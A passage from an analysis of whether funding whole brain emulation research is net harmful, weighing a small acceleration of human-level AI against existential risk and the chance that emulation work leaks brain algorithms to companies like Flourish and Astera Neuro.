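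But the benefit is tiny too. If bringing human-level AI forward by a year adds one percentage point to existential risk, bringing it forward by 0.8 days adds 0.0021 points, seven times the estimated benefit of the grant. The harm and benefit are equal if a year's acceleration adds about 0.14 points, so on the memo's figures, a funder who thinks an extra year of preparation reduces the risk by more than that should expect the grant to do more harm than good.

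The 3% is an average, and the memo's single most likely value is zero, which would mean no harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that past averages are a poor guide, because a project that came close to a human emulation would make the brain's algorithms far easier to copy than neuroscience ever has. It points to Flourish, which has $500 million in funding and is already looking for the brain's core algorithm, and to Astera Neuro, which has similar plans and funding. If either company succeeds first, an emulation project would have little left to leak. Until then, both are likely to use whatever an emulation project discovers.
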